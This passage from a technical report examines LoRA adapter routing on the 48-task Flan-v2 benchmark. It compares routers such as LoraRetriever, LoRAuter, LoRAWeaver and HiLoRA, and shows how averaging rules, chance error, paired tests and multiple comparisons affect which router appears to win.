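Scores fell by at most 0.4 points without the labels. The scores for automatic groups are slightly inflated because they are the best over several numbers of groups. A few large groups worked best when the tested task was missing, and smaller groups worked best when it was present. Each adapter was still trained on one labelled dataset, so the result concerns how to choose among adapters. It also concerns labels for datasets, and testing labels for whole families would need a catalogue with ten or twelve entries.

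### Different groups at different depths

Ostapenko and colleagues combine the weights from every layer into one vector per task, which gives a single grouping of tasks for the whole model. D Souza and colleagues looked at each layer separately, using 48 Flan-v2 adapters for Llama 2. For each task, they averaged the model's internal representations of 20 training examples, passed the average through the task's adapter, and recorded the direction of the change the adapter produced. They then compared these directions for every pair of tasks.

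The similarity maps do not show stable groups of tasks. Related tasks look more alike in some layers, but other layers show different patterns. This fits the router's results, which were worst when it had to use the same adapters at every layer. However, the researchers read the maps by eye and did not calculate how well any layer matches FLAN's families, so a few layers could still match them.

Su and colleagues found a related difference when they compared a maths adapter with a programming adapter on Mistral. The two overlapped most in the lower layers and less further up. Zhao and colleagues had likewise found that a jointly tuned Llama 2 learned shared features in its first nine layers and specialised after that. If this pattern holds, two tasks may belong together at layer 5 but not at layer 25, and the ten groups are a kind of average across layers.

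### What human families are still good for

One can reply that families are meant to describe what a person asks the model to do, not the model's weights, and that this is what a reader of a test result wants to know. If a researcher held out group 2 and reported a gain of five points, the reader would learn that the model had improved at some mixture of judging film reviews, translating German and restoring punctuation. A researcher who used Mistral would have a different group 2, so the two results could not be compared. A family such as translation means the same thing for every model, and anyone can check whether a dataset belongs to it.

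I find this a convincing reason to report scores by family, but a less convincing reason to trust a family hold-out. A hold-out is meant to remove training data that resembles the test, and a resemblance that people overlook can still help the model. FLAN's rule left the coreference datasets in training when WNLI was the test, yet Phi-2's adapters group WNLI with those datasets. A researcher could still test by human-defined family, but use the adapters to find close relatives in other families and leave those out of training too. Training small adapters takes much less compute than retraining a whole model for each family, as Wei and colleagues did.

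Such a check would produce false alarms, because similar weights are only a rough sign of transfer. Phi-2's adapter for MNLI is similar to its adapters for the paraphrase datasets, yet when Krishna and colleagues tuned a small Llama model on MNLI, its paraphrase score rose barely more than after tuning on film reviews.

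## The 48-task Flan-v2 benchmark for adapters

When papers on LoRA adapters report results "on Flan-v2", they often mean a benchmark of 48 tasks, each with a ready-made adapter, rather than the full collection of about 1,800 tasks. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark for *LoraRetriever* to imitate a chatbot service, where requests of every kind arrive mixed together without task labels. They also published the adapters, so other groups can test, without training anything, how well a model performs when one adapter is missing.

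*Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* reused the 48 tasks later in 2024. Dhasade and colleagues tested their router LoRAuter on them in January 2026, and D Souza and colleagues did the same with LoRAWeaver later that year.

### What the benchmark contains

| Family | Tasks | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | CB, WNLI, SNLI, QNLI, RTE, MNLI (two test sets), ANLI (three rounds) | 495 |
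| Translation | eight language pairs | 400 |
| Reading comprehension | MultiRC, SQuAD v1, SQuAD v2, OpenbookQA, BoolQ, DROP | 300 |
| Closed-book question answering | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ARC-easy, ARC-challenge | 200 |
| Commonsense reasoning | StoryCloze, PIQA, COPA, HellaSwag | 200 |
| Paraphrase detection | PAWS, QQP, MRPC, STS-B | 200 |
| Sentiment analysis | SST-2, Yelp, IMDB, Sentiment140 | 200 |
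| Struct-to-text | WebNLG, DART, E2E, CommonGen | 200 |
| Coreference resolution | DPR, WSC | 100 |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | CosmosQA, ReCoRD | 100 |

These are the ten families that Wei and colleagues tested in 2021, with nearly the same datasets. The benchmark has none of the material that was new in Flan 2022, such as the tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions or the chain-of-thought data, so despite its name it is closer to a small copy of FLAN's original test.

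Each task has 50 test examples, except CB with 45, for a total of 2,395. *LoraRetriever* gives 6,000, which doesn't match 48 tasks with 50 examples each. The model gets no worked examples and writes its answer as free text, even when the prompt lists options. Scoring uses exact match for eight families, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for struct-to-text.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues trained the adapters on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each adapter for the smaller model has about 3.15 million parameters, and all 48 together take up about 0.6 gigabytes.

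### How the methods choose adapters

*LoraHub* (2023) is older than the benchmark and serves as a baseline in it. For a new task, it looks for a single blend of existing adapters:

A* = Σ wᵢAᵢ and B* = Σ wᵢBᵢ

An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights wᵢ, testing each blend on a few labelled examples of the new task, and keeps the best blend after a fixed number of steps. The model uses that blend for every question from the task. The other methods are routers, which choose adapters for each question separately.

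LoraRetriever represents each adapter by the average of the vectors that a sentence encoder produces for about 20 training examples from the adapter's task. It encodes each incoming question the same way and selects the three adapters whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's. By default it runs all three and averages their outputs, though Zhao, Gan and colleagues also tried using only the top adapter and averaging the three adapters' weights. They trained the encoder on examples from 40% of the tasks to place examples of the same task close together. The right adapter ranked first for 63% of questions and in the top three for 89%.

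LoRAuter chooses an adapter for each task in its catalogue by elimination. It tests the available adapters on a few labelled examples, drops the weaker ones, and tests the rest on more examples until one is left. That adapter may have been trained on a different task. For each question, LoRAuter finds the three most similar tasks and adds up the outputs of their adapters, giving more weight to closer tasks. The method uses an encoder that Zhao, Gan and colleagues had trained on some of the same 48 tasks, although Dhasade and colleagues call the method training-free. A test that withholds a task's adapter may therefore still use a task the encoder was trained on.

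LoRAWeaver needs no trained encoder and chooses separately at every layer where the adapters attach. It passes the question's average internal representation h through each adapter and compares the result with p, the direction that the adapter gives to examples from its own training data:

score = cos(BAh, p)

The method combines the three highest-scoring adapters at that layer, with weights that depend on their scores. An adapter scores well if it shifts the question's representation in the same direction as it shifts those of its own examples. D Souza and colleagues also tried comparing the representations before they passed through the adapters. In tests of the 7B model with the task's own adapter withheld, this lowered the average score from 47.7 to 39.5.

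### With and without the task's own adapter

In the easiest setting, the router can use all 48 adapters, including the one trained on the task the question comes from. This setting tests whether the router can find that adapter and use it well.

In the cross-task setting, the router can use only the other 47 adapters, but some of these were trained on tasks very similar to the held-out one. For a question from ARC-challenge, it can still use the adapter for ARC-easy. MNLI has one training set and two test sets, but the benchmark counts it as two tasks with an adapter each. If one MNLI adapter is excluded, the router still has the other, which was probably trained on the same examples.

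Papers name these settings differently. Zhao, Gan and colleagues use "OOD" (out-of-domain) when the task's own adapter is missing, as do Dhasade and colleagues. D Souza and colleagues call that setting "cross-task" and reserve "OOD" for outside benchmarks that have no matching adapter, such as MMLU.

Dhasade and colleagues add an intermediate setting in which the router can't use the task's own adapter but can test the other adapters on the task's labelled examples. This raised the 7B average from 88.4% to 92.7% of what the tasks' own adapters score. Coreference resolution gained the most, from 54.0 to 65.0, and inference rose from 64.0 to 69.3. Closed-book question answering fell slightly, from 47.5 to 46.0.

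Another test replaced the 48 adapters with 1,567 public ones from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. LoRAuter still reached 85.7% without the task's adapter or examples. That is impressive for an uncurated pool, but it is weak evidence of generalisation across tasks, because nobody knows what most of these adapters were trained on, and some may have been trained on the datasets used in the test.

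### LoRAWeaver's results by family

The table gives LoRAWeaver's scores on the 7B model, with ROUGE-L for struct-to-text. "Own adapter" is the oracle adapter used alone. The last two columns show LoRAWeaver's score in the cross-task setting minus the own adapter's score.

| Family | Own adapter | LoRAWeaver, own adapter available | LoRAWeaver, own adapter withheld | Difference, 7B | Difference, 13B |
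|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | 53.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 | +11.0 | −16.0 |
| Closed-book question answering | 44.5 | 48.0 | 47.0 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| Sentiment analysis | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 13.0 | 12.6 | 11.5 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 63.0 | 59.5 | 58.5 | −4.5 | +4.0 |
| Paraphrase detection | 65.0 | 59.0 | 55.0 | −10.0 | −15.0 |
| Natural language inference | 72.5 | 64.2 | 61.8 | −10.7 | −2.8 |
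| Reading comprehension | 67.7 | 53.0 | 51.0 | −16.7 | −3.3 |
| Struct-to-text | 56.5 | 39.8 | 36.0 | −20.5 | −16.6 |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 71.0 | 47.0 | 39.0 | −32.0 | −24.0 |
| *Macro average* | 58.2 | 50.2 | 47.7 | −10.5 | −8.2 |

The macro average fell by about ten points, but only paraphrase detection and inference lost about that much. On the 7B model, the other results range from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 32. The average also counts struct-to-text three times, once for each of its ROUGE scores.

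The gain in closed-book question answering comes from ARC-easy, which rose from 50% to 72%, while the other three tasks fell by 2 to 6 points each. On the 13B model, ARC-easy's own adapter scores 92% and routing only matches it, so the 7B gain reflects a weak ARC-easy adapter more than a general improvement on closed-book questions.

The coreference result doesn't hold on the larger model either. The 7B adapters for DPR and WSC average 53% on questions with two possible answers. The 13B adapters reach 76%, and routing without them gives 60%.

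The inference tasks lost very different amounts of accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 8 and 6 points on the two MNLI test sets, as expected if each MNLI adapter can replace the other. On QNLI it fell from 94% to 58%, which accounts for a third of the family's loss. QNLI is built from reading-comprehension questions, and no other inference task in the pool is like it.

Most of the loss in paraphrase detection comes from PAWS, which fell from 90% to 64%. The sentences in a PAWS pair share nearly all their words whether or not they mean the same thing, so a model can't rely on shared words as it can in other paraphrase datasets. MRPC rose from 60% to 64%, but that is still below the 68% accuracy of always answering "yes".

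The middle columns show that most of LoRAWeaver's shortfall remains even when it can use the tasks' own adapters. On average, it scores 8.0 points below those adapters when they are available and another 2.5 points lower when they are withheld. In reading comprehension with commonsense, 24 points of the 32-point gap remain with the right adapter in the pool.

Mixing adapters probably causes much of this. Zhao, Gan and colleagues found that using only the top retrieved adapter gave 69.0 in this family, the same as the task's own adapter, whereas averaging the outputs of three gave 46.0. But when they withheld the task's own adapter, the mixture did better, scoring 40.0 against 30.0. Dhasade and colleagues also found that three adapters beat one in this setting, by 88.4% to 81.8% on the 7B average. *Retrieval-Augmented Mixture of LoRA Experts for Uploadable Machine Learning* (2024), a follow-up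 to LoraRetriever, learns a weight for each adapter, which is meant to avoid this trade-off.

The next table compares the three routers on the 7B model in the cross-task setting, each as its own developers measured it.

| Family | LoraRetriever | LoRAuter | LoRAWeaver | Own adapter, range over the three papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | 49.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 51.0–53.0 |
| Closed-book question answering | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 44.0–45.0 |
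| Sentiment analysis | 90.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 50.0 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 62.5–63.0 |
| Paraphrase detection | 45.5 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 63.5–65.5 |
| Natural language inference | 64.3 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 72.3–73.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 47.3 | 47.3 | 51.0 | 67.3–67.7 |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 69.0–71.0 |

All three routers lose about 30 points on reading comprehension with commonsense and 17 to 20 on reading comprehension. They choose adapters in such different ways that they probably all lose points because the pool lacks good substitutes for these tasks. Scores on coreference and commonsense reasoning depend much more on the router, with gaps of 15 and 13 points between the best and worst.

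Dhasade and colleagues report a 5.2-point lead over LoraRetriever on the 7B cross-task average. However, they give LoraRetriever's score on inference tasks as 56.5, while the *LoraRetriever* paper reports 64.3. Using the higher score would shrink the lead to about 4.1 points.

### Withholding a whole family

None of these cross-task tests removes a family completely, but *HiLoRA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one that does. It uses 50 adapters for the 7B model and groups the tasks slightly differently, with most question-answering datasets in one family and new families for text correction and word-level tasks. The test withholds the adapters for one family at a time, which repeats FLAN's 2021 test without the retraining.

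HiLoRA routes pieces of adapters. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r simple parts:

BAx = Σ bᵢ(aᵢ · x)

Here aᵢ is a row of A and bᵢ is the matching column of B. HiLoRA fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors of 20 examples from each adapter's task and calculates the question's likelihood under each distribution. If the question closely fits one or more adapters, HiLoRA keeps only those. Otherwise it keeps at least three, and more when the question is unlike anything in the pool. For each token, it then activates the 40% of their parts with the largest aᵢ · x.

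| Withheld family | Own adapters | HiLoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | 48.0 | 61.6 | +13.6 |
| Translation | 22.0 | 20.8 | −1.2 |
| Sentiment analysis | 59.9 | 54.4 | −5.4 |
| Question answering | 59.7 | 47.0 | −12.7 |
| Paraphrase detection | 66.9 | 53.1 | −13.8 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 67.1 | 52.8 | −14.4 |
| Struct-to-text | 44.5 | 28.3 | −16.2 |
| Natural language inference | 63.1 | 46.5 | −16.6 |
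| Word-level tasks | 67.0 | 46.1 | −20.9 |
| Text correction | 54.7 | 31.0 | −23.8 |

The effect of removing a whole task family is clearest for inference, because Han and colleagues also tested HiLoRA with half of the inference adapters in the pool. They split the ten inference tasks into five seen tasks, whose adapters stayed in the pool, and five unseen tasks, whose adapters were removed. HiLoRA averaged 63.4 on the ten, against 65.1 for the tasks' own adapters. (The own-adapter average is 63.1 elsewhere in the paper, with no explanation for the difference.) With every inference adapter removed, HiLoRA scored 46.5. Guessing would score about 38 on this mixture of two-way and three-way tasks, so HiLoRA lost more than half of its margin over guessing. The comparison slightly favours the 63.4 figure, since five of the ten tasks still had their own adapter.

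In the test with half the family present, HiLoRA beat the tasks' own adapters on five of the ten. Two were ANLI's third round and QNLI, which Han and colleagues name as seen tasks. The others were ANLI's second round, SNLI (69.5 against 67.4) and RTE (74.4 against 73.0). These leads are about two points or less, and HiLoRA wasn't the best router on SNLI or RTE. The adapters' own scores also differ widely from those in D Souza and colleagues' test, where the SNLI adapter scored 96% and the RTE adapter only 54%. The two studies may have used different adapters, so a task's own adapter may not be the same baseline in both.

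The abstract of *HiLoRA* reports accuracy gains of up to 55% on the 7B model. That figure matches the coreference result, where HiLoRA scores 61.6 and a baseline that merges all the adapters into one scores 7.0. HiLoRA's scores differ by a few points from those of the strongest competing router in each task family, and LoraRetriever's method scores slightly higher on paraphrase detection and word-level tasks.

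Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on FLAN-T5-Large, and the largest loss was only 4.3 points. FLAN-T5 had already trained on these families as part of Flan 2022, so removing the adapters doesn't make the tasks unseen, and the small loss doesn't show that its adapters transfer better. Only the Llama 2 results give much evidence about unseen families.

### Why a task's own adapter can lose

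The adapter trained on a task may not be the best one for it, so the "oracle" is not necessarily an upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues had already found better substitutes for 23% of the adapters in the Phi-2 library.

For each of the 48 tasks, Dhasade and colleagues picked the adapter that scored highest on separate validation examples, whatever it had been trained on. On the 7B model, the chosen adapters averaged 104.4% of the scores of the adapters trained on each task. Coreference rose from 51.0 to 59.0, closed-book question answering from 44.0 to 50.5 and paraphrase detection from 63.5 to 69.0. On the 13B model, the average was 100.3%, so choosing adapters this way barely improved on using each task's own.

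LoRAuter scores 101.2% with all adapters available. It clearly beats the tasks' own adapters in coreference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, beats them by half a point in sentiment analysis, and trails them in the other six families. A single well-chosen adapter per task does better than LoRAuter, so this result doesn't show that combining adapters creates abilities no single adapter has.

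D Souza and colleagues suggest that LoRAWeaver can beat the oracle because it uses different adapters at different layers. Their example is ARC-challenge on the 13B model, where LoRAWeaver scored 70% and the oracle 66% with the task's adapter available. But LoGo, a router that makes one choice and uses it at every layer, also scored 70%, so the gain doesn't require varying the adapters by layer. The gain amounts to two questions out of 50.

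The oracle can also be weak because of how a study runs it. For the 13B model, D Souza and colleagues report that the tasks' own adapters score 58.0 in reading comprehension and 56.5 in closed-book question answering. With the same published adapters and test examples, Zhao, Gan and colleagues report 76.0 and 64.0, and Dhasade and colleagues report 76.3 and 65.0. LoRAWeaver's 63.0 in closed-book question answering is higher than D Souza and colleagues' oracle score but lower than the other two. In reading comprehension, LoRAWeaver is 3.3 points below the oracle in the table above, but it would be about 21 points below the oracle scores from the other two studies.

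Coreference on the 7B model is the extreme case. The adapters trained on coreference score between 48 and 53 in the four studies, and guessing between two candidates scores 50. A router that beats them is only outperforming adapters that learned almost nothing useful about the task.

### The missing score for the untuned model

None of the four papers includes untuned Llama 2 in its table of results by family, and D Souza and colleagues also omit it from their task-by-task results. Without it, a reader can't tell how much the borrowed adapters helped. LoRAWeaver's 64.0 on coreference would be a gain of two points if the untuned model scored 62, but 59 points if it scored 5. Most of that larger gain might come from learning to reply with one of the two candidates instead of a full sentence.

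The form of an answer can matter this much in some of the benchmark's own results. In Zhao, Gan and colleagues' test, LoraHub scored 1.0% on coreference and 0.5% on sentiment, where guessing would give about 50%. A model can score that low only if nearly all its answers are in the wrong form. LoraHub scored 89.5 on sentiment when D Souza and colleagues fitted a separate blend to 20 labelled examples of each tested task. They left LoraHub out of the cross-task comparison because it needs those examples.

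D Souza and colleagues do report the untuned model on the outside benchmarks. The next table gives the 7B results, with the range over all seven routers they tested.

| Benchmark | Untuned | LoRAWeaver | All routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.2 | 47.9 | 42.3–49.3 |
| BBH (seven of its 23 tasks) | 39.3 | 40.5 | 36.2–40.5 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 16.5 | 23.6 | 18.1–26.8 |
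| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 3.9 | 2.3–4.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4–3.8 |

On MMLU, every router gains at least 12 points over the untuned model, while the best and worst routers are only 7 points apart. Adding adapters from this pool therefore matters more than which router chooses them. Several of the adapters were trained on multiple-choice datasets such as ARC and OpenbookQA, so the model may have learned mainly how to answer multiple-choice questions. The untuned model's score on AQuA supports this, since it is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

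The untuned model's scores of zero on the two maths sets are probably also due in part to the form of its answers. It had 256 tokens for each answer and got none exactly right. The routers scored only up to 4.6%, so knowing the expected form didn't help much with problems that need several steps of arithmetic.

One programming result looks like an artefact of the scoring. On describing Python code in words, the untuned model scored 15.2 BLEU and four routers all scored exactly 50.8, but no router scored above 0.7 on the same task for Java code. The four routers choose adapters differently, so their identical scores suggest that the models were producing much the same text whatever adapters they used.

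HydraLoRA, R-LoRA and MeTA-LoRA train adapters jointly on a similar subset of Flan-v2 but report only BBH. HydraLoRA, for example, pairs one shared A matrix with several B matrices and learns how to combine them. SMoRA goes further and, as Han and colleagues describe it, treats each rank of an adapter as a small expert. These designs can be compared on BBH, but BBH doesn't measure whether joint training helped paraphrase detection or hurt inference. The adapters in the 48-task pool improved MMLU by 18 points and BBH by 1.2, so a study that reported only BBH would have missed most of their effect.

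## One results table under different averages

When the routers can't use a task's own adapter, LoRAWeaver scores higher than LoraRetriever in nearly every family, so almost any average puts it ahead. The scores are much closer when all 48 adapters are available. LoraRetriever then has the higher macro average on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (52.1 to 50.2), while LoRAWeaver has the higher one on the 13-billion-parameter version (56.9 to 54.6). D Souza and colleagues call their method, LoRAWeaver, competitive with LoraRetriever. Other ways of averaging would have supported a stronger or a weaker claim.

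The table gives the two routers' published family scores for this setting. Every other average, count and error estimate for the routers in this section was calculated for this report from the scores in their paper.

| Family | LoRAWeaver, 7B | LoraRetriever, 7B | LoRAWeaver, 13B | LoraRetriever, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struct-to-text, ROUGE-1 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 47.6 | 56.6 |
| Struct-to-text, ROUGE-2 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 33.5 |
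| Struct-to-text, ROUGE-L | 39.8 | 47.4 | 41.1 | 50.4 |
| Translation | 12.6 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Closed-book question answering | 48.0 | 31.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 59.5 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Coreference resolution | 63.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Natural language inference | 64.2 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 71.4 |
| Paraphrase detection | 59.0 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.5 |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 47.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
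| Reading comprehension | 53.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 89.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| *Published macro average* | 50.2 | 52.1 | 56.9 | 54.6 |

### Twelve rows for ten families

Because each ROUGE score has its own row, struct-to-text makes up a quarter of the average, and every other family makes up a twelfth. On the 7B model, LoraRetriever's twelve scores add up to 23.4 points more than LoRAWeaver's, and 22.5 of those points come from struct-to-text. If we keep only ROUGE-L, LoraRetriever averages 54.4 and LoRAWeaver 53.5, so LoraRetriever's lead shrinks from 1.9 points to less than one. On the 13B model, the same change doubles LoRAWeaver's lead, from 2.3 points to 4.6.

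The 13B result also depends heavily on reading comprehension with commonsense, where LoRAWeaver scores 69 and LoraRetriever 32. This family has only two datasets with 50 test questions each. Without its row, LoraRetriever leads by 56.7 to 55.8. Most of the gap comes from CosmosQA, where LoRAWeaver answers 84% of the questions correctly and LoraRetriever 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. If LoraRetriever had matched LoRAWeaver on CosmosQA, which would have taken 29 more correct answers out of 2,395 test questions overall, it would have had the higher published average, at 57.0 to 56.9.

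Dropping a family is a useful way to test how much an average depends on it, but an odd-looking result is not a reason to exclude a family. The next table adds several other ways of comparing the two routers. Wherever struct-to-text counts once, its score is ROUGE-L.

| Rule | LoRAWeaver, 7B | LoraRetriever, 7B | LoRAWeaver, 13B | LoraRetriever, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published mean of 12 rows | 50.2 | 52.1 | 56.9 | 54.6 |
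| The same without reading comprehension with commonsense | 50.5 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| Mean of ten families | 53.5 | 54.4 | 61.1 | 56.5 |
| The same without reading comprehension with commonsense | 54.2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| Mean of 48 tasks | 51.3 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| Families won | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Tasks won | 24 | 21 | 27 | 19 |
| Mean percentage of the oracle's score, ten families | 91.1 | 90.4 | 95.0 | 89.7 |
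| Mean win rate against the seven other routers (%) | 75.7 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 72.1 |

On the 13B model, LoRAWeaver leads under eight of the nine rules, so its advantage there does not depend much on the choice of rule. On the 7B model, LoraRetriever leads under five and LoRAWeaver under four.

Counting wins ignores the size of each gap, which is the opposite weakness to averaging. On the 13B model, LoraRetriever wins sentiment analysis by one answer in 200 and LoRAWeaver wins coreference by one in 100. Each win counts as much as the 37-point gap in reading comprehension with commonsense. On the 7B model, the winner also depends on the unit counted, since LoraRetriever wins more families and LoRAWeaver wins more tasks. In paraphrase detection, for example, each router wins two of the four datasets, but LoraRetriever wins the family because it leads by 28 points on PAWS.

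### Dividing by the oracle's score

Dhasade and colleagues avoid mixing units by averaging each task's score as a share of the oracle's:

N = (s₁/o₁ + s₂/o₂ + … + s_K/o_K) / K

Here s is the router's score on a task and o is the oracle's. Translation has a substantial effect on the result under this formula, but almost no effect on the published average, because BLEU scores are low and all eight routers score between 10.7 and 12.8 on the 7B model. After division by the oracle's family scores, one BLEU point in translation becomes 7.7 percentage points, while one point of accuracy in sentiment analysis becomes 1.1.

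Dividing by the oracle's score also gives more weight to gains on tasks where the oracle is weak. LoRAWeaver's 63% on coreference with the 7B model counts as 119%, because the oracle scored only 53%. On the Turkish–English task with the 13B model, the oracle scores 2.4 BLEU, LoRAWeaver 4.3 and LoraRetriever 2.7. All three scores are very poor, but after division LoRAWeaver gets 179% and LoraRetriever 113%.

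The result also depends on whether the division uses family scores or individual task scores. On the 13B model, dividing family scores gives LoraRetriever 89.7%, while dividing task by task, as Dhasade and colleagues do, gives it 95.6%. LoRAWeaver rises from 95.0% to 99.1%. A reader could think 99.1% means LoRAWeaver nearly matches the tasks' own adapters, but its published average is 5.8 points below theirs. In the task-by-task figure, gains on tasks with weak adapters offset losses elsewhere. LoRAuter's 98.8% on the same model is also calculated task by task.

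Another method compares each score with guessing instead of with an oracle. Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, use it to average 22 tasks:

adjusted score = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Here a is the accuracy and b is a fixed baseline, such as 0.5 for a choice between two options, so b doesn't depend on how well somebody trained an adapter. But the formula enlarges differences in accuracy on tasks with a high baseline. It doubles them on two-way tasks and multiplies them by 2.6 on BoolQ, where b is 0.62. In a comparison by Shen and Li, one model led another by 1.6 points on the 22-task average, and BoolQ alone accounted for 1.5 of those points.

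### How far chance can move a score

If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy. With 50 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points, so the interval is about ±14 points. With 100 questions it is ±10 points, and with 200 it is ±7. The interval also narrows as accuracy moves away from 50%. For sentiment analysis, with 200 questions and accuracy near 90%, it is about ±4 points.

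In the 48-task benchmark, the ±14 applies to a single task and the ±10 to the two smallest families, coreference and reading comprehension with commonsense. D Souza and colleagues report no intervals or significance tests. A gap between two routers is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. If the routers' mistakes are independent, the variances add, and a gap on 100 questions near 50% accuracy has an interval of about ±14 points. In reading comprehension with commonsense, the 13-point gap on the 7B model lies within that range, while the 37-point gap on the 13B model is far outside it.

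Averaging cancels some of the error. On the same assumption, and ignoring error in ROUGE and BLEU, the gap between two published macro averages has an interval of about ±2 points. LoraRetriever's lead on the 7B model (1.9) and LoRAWeaver's on the 13B model (2.3) are both about that size. With struct-to-text counted once, the interval is closer to ±3 points. The 7B gap is now less than a point, well inside the interval, while the 13B gap is 4.6 points, outside it.

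### Comparing answers to the same questions

When two routers answer the same questions, their mistakes are usually correlated, because both tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. A paired test uses this by setting aside the questions that both get right or both get wrong.

McNemar's test uses x, the number of questions that only the first system answers correctly, and y, the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (x − y)/n, where n is the total number of questions. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the probability that x + y tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly.

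Shen and Li applied the test to looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. They compared two training methods: one carries the training signal back through the last eight passes, and the other carries it back through only the last four and uses the time saved for extra training steps. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, one pair of models disagreed on 557 of 5,153 questions. Only the eight-pass model was right on 280 of these, and only the four-pass model on the other 277, a split that chance would easily produce (p = 0.93).

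In another pair, the eight-pass model alone was right on 340 questions and the other model alone was right on 255, a lead of 1.65 points for the eight-pass model. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the interval on that lead is ±1.7 points, which just includes zero. The paired interval is ±0.9 points, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.0006.

The same calculation could show whether some of the gaps between LoRAWeaver and LoraRetriever are convincing, but it needs the answers to individual questions, and the published tables contain only percentages. For example, the 13-point gap on 100 questions (60% against 47%) would be convincing if the routers disagreed on 21 questions, split 17 to 4 (p = 0.007), but not if they disagreed on 53, split 33 to 20 (p = 0.10).

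### Ten families give ten chances of a false alarm

A researcher who tests ten families separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a good chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. If two systems are equally good and the tests are independent, the probability is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Testing the ten families on both model sizes raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 64%. Across 48 tasks, a researcher should expect between two and three false alarms.

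The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten families a difference is significant only if p is below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that would fall below the previous one to match it. Shen and Li used it on six LAMBADA comparisons. The smallest p-value, 0.0006, became 0.003 and remained significant. The other five were all above 0.2 before correction.

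Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small test sets even less informative. With ten families, a Bonferroni correction widens the interval on 100 questions from ±10 points to ±14. Researchers can limit this widening by choosing a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as descriptive. Shen and Li fixed 14 main comparisons before they looked at the test scores, and state that their intervals for individual tasks and families are uncorrected.

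### A family result that retraining did not reproduce

Reporting results by family also has risks, as the looped models show. Shen and Li sorted their 22 tasks into five families and trained each version from several random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. At the longest training time, the eight-pass models from the first two seeds led in all five families. In reading comprehension (SQuAD, CoQA and BoolQ), they led by 5.5 and 3.9 points.

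They then retrained both versions from two new seeds and tested them on the same tasks. The reading-comprehension differences were +0.6 and −1.1, and the average lead over all 22 tasks fell from 2.2 points to 0.3. When training was much shorter, the eight-pass models led in reading comprehension for all five seeds, so some family results were consistent across seeds.

The 95% interval on the original 2.2-point lead ran from 1.5 to 3.0, well above the later 0.3. Shen and Li calculated it by resampling the test questions while keeping the trained models fixed, so it shows how much the lead might change with different questions, but not with different training runs.

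BoolQ accounts for most of the swing in reading comprehension. The eight-pass models led on it by 15.0 and 9.0 adjusted points with the first two seeds and trailed by 1.7 and 3.9 with the new seeds. BoolQ has 3,270 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the swing, and a larger test set would not have prevented the mistake. More training runs would have exposed it sooner.

The LoRAWeaver comparison does not measure this variation because D Souza and colleagues used one published adapter for each task and model size. Retraining all 48 might change some family scores by several points.

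### Win rates and votes

A mean win rate looks at how many rivals a system beats, and ignores how far apart the scores are. With N systems and K families,

W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / (K(N − 1))

where w is the number of rivals the system beats in a family and a tie counts as half. The measure needs no common unit, and a single extreme score can't dominate it. Its main flaw is that the order of two systems can depend on which others are in the table.

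On the 7B model, LoraRetriever beats LoRAWeaver in six of ten task families when the two are compared directly, but LoRAWeaver has the higher win rate in the full field of eight routers, 75.7% to 73.6%. LoraRetriever comes last in closed-book question answering, so it loses one family in the direct comparison but seven contests in the full field.

Rank aggregation ranks the systems from best to worst within each family, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. In a Borda count, a system earns one point for every rival ranked below it, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. LoRAWeaver therefore wins the Borda count on the 7B model. Condorcet's rule picks any system that beats every other one head to head. LoraRetriever wins under this rule because it beats each of the other seven routers in at least six families.

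Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One of those conditions is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

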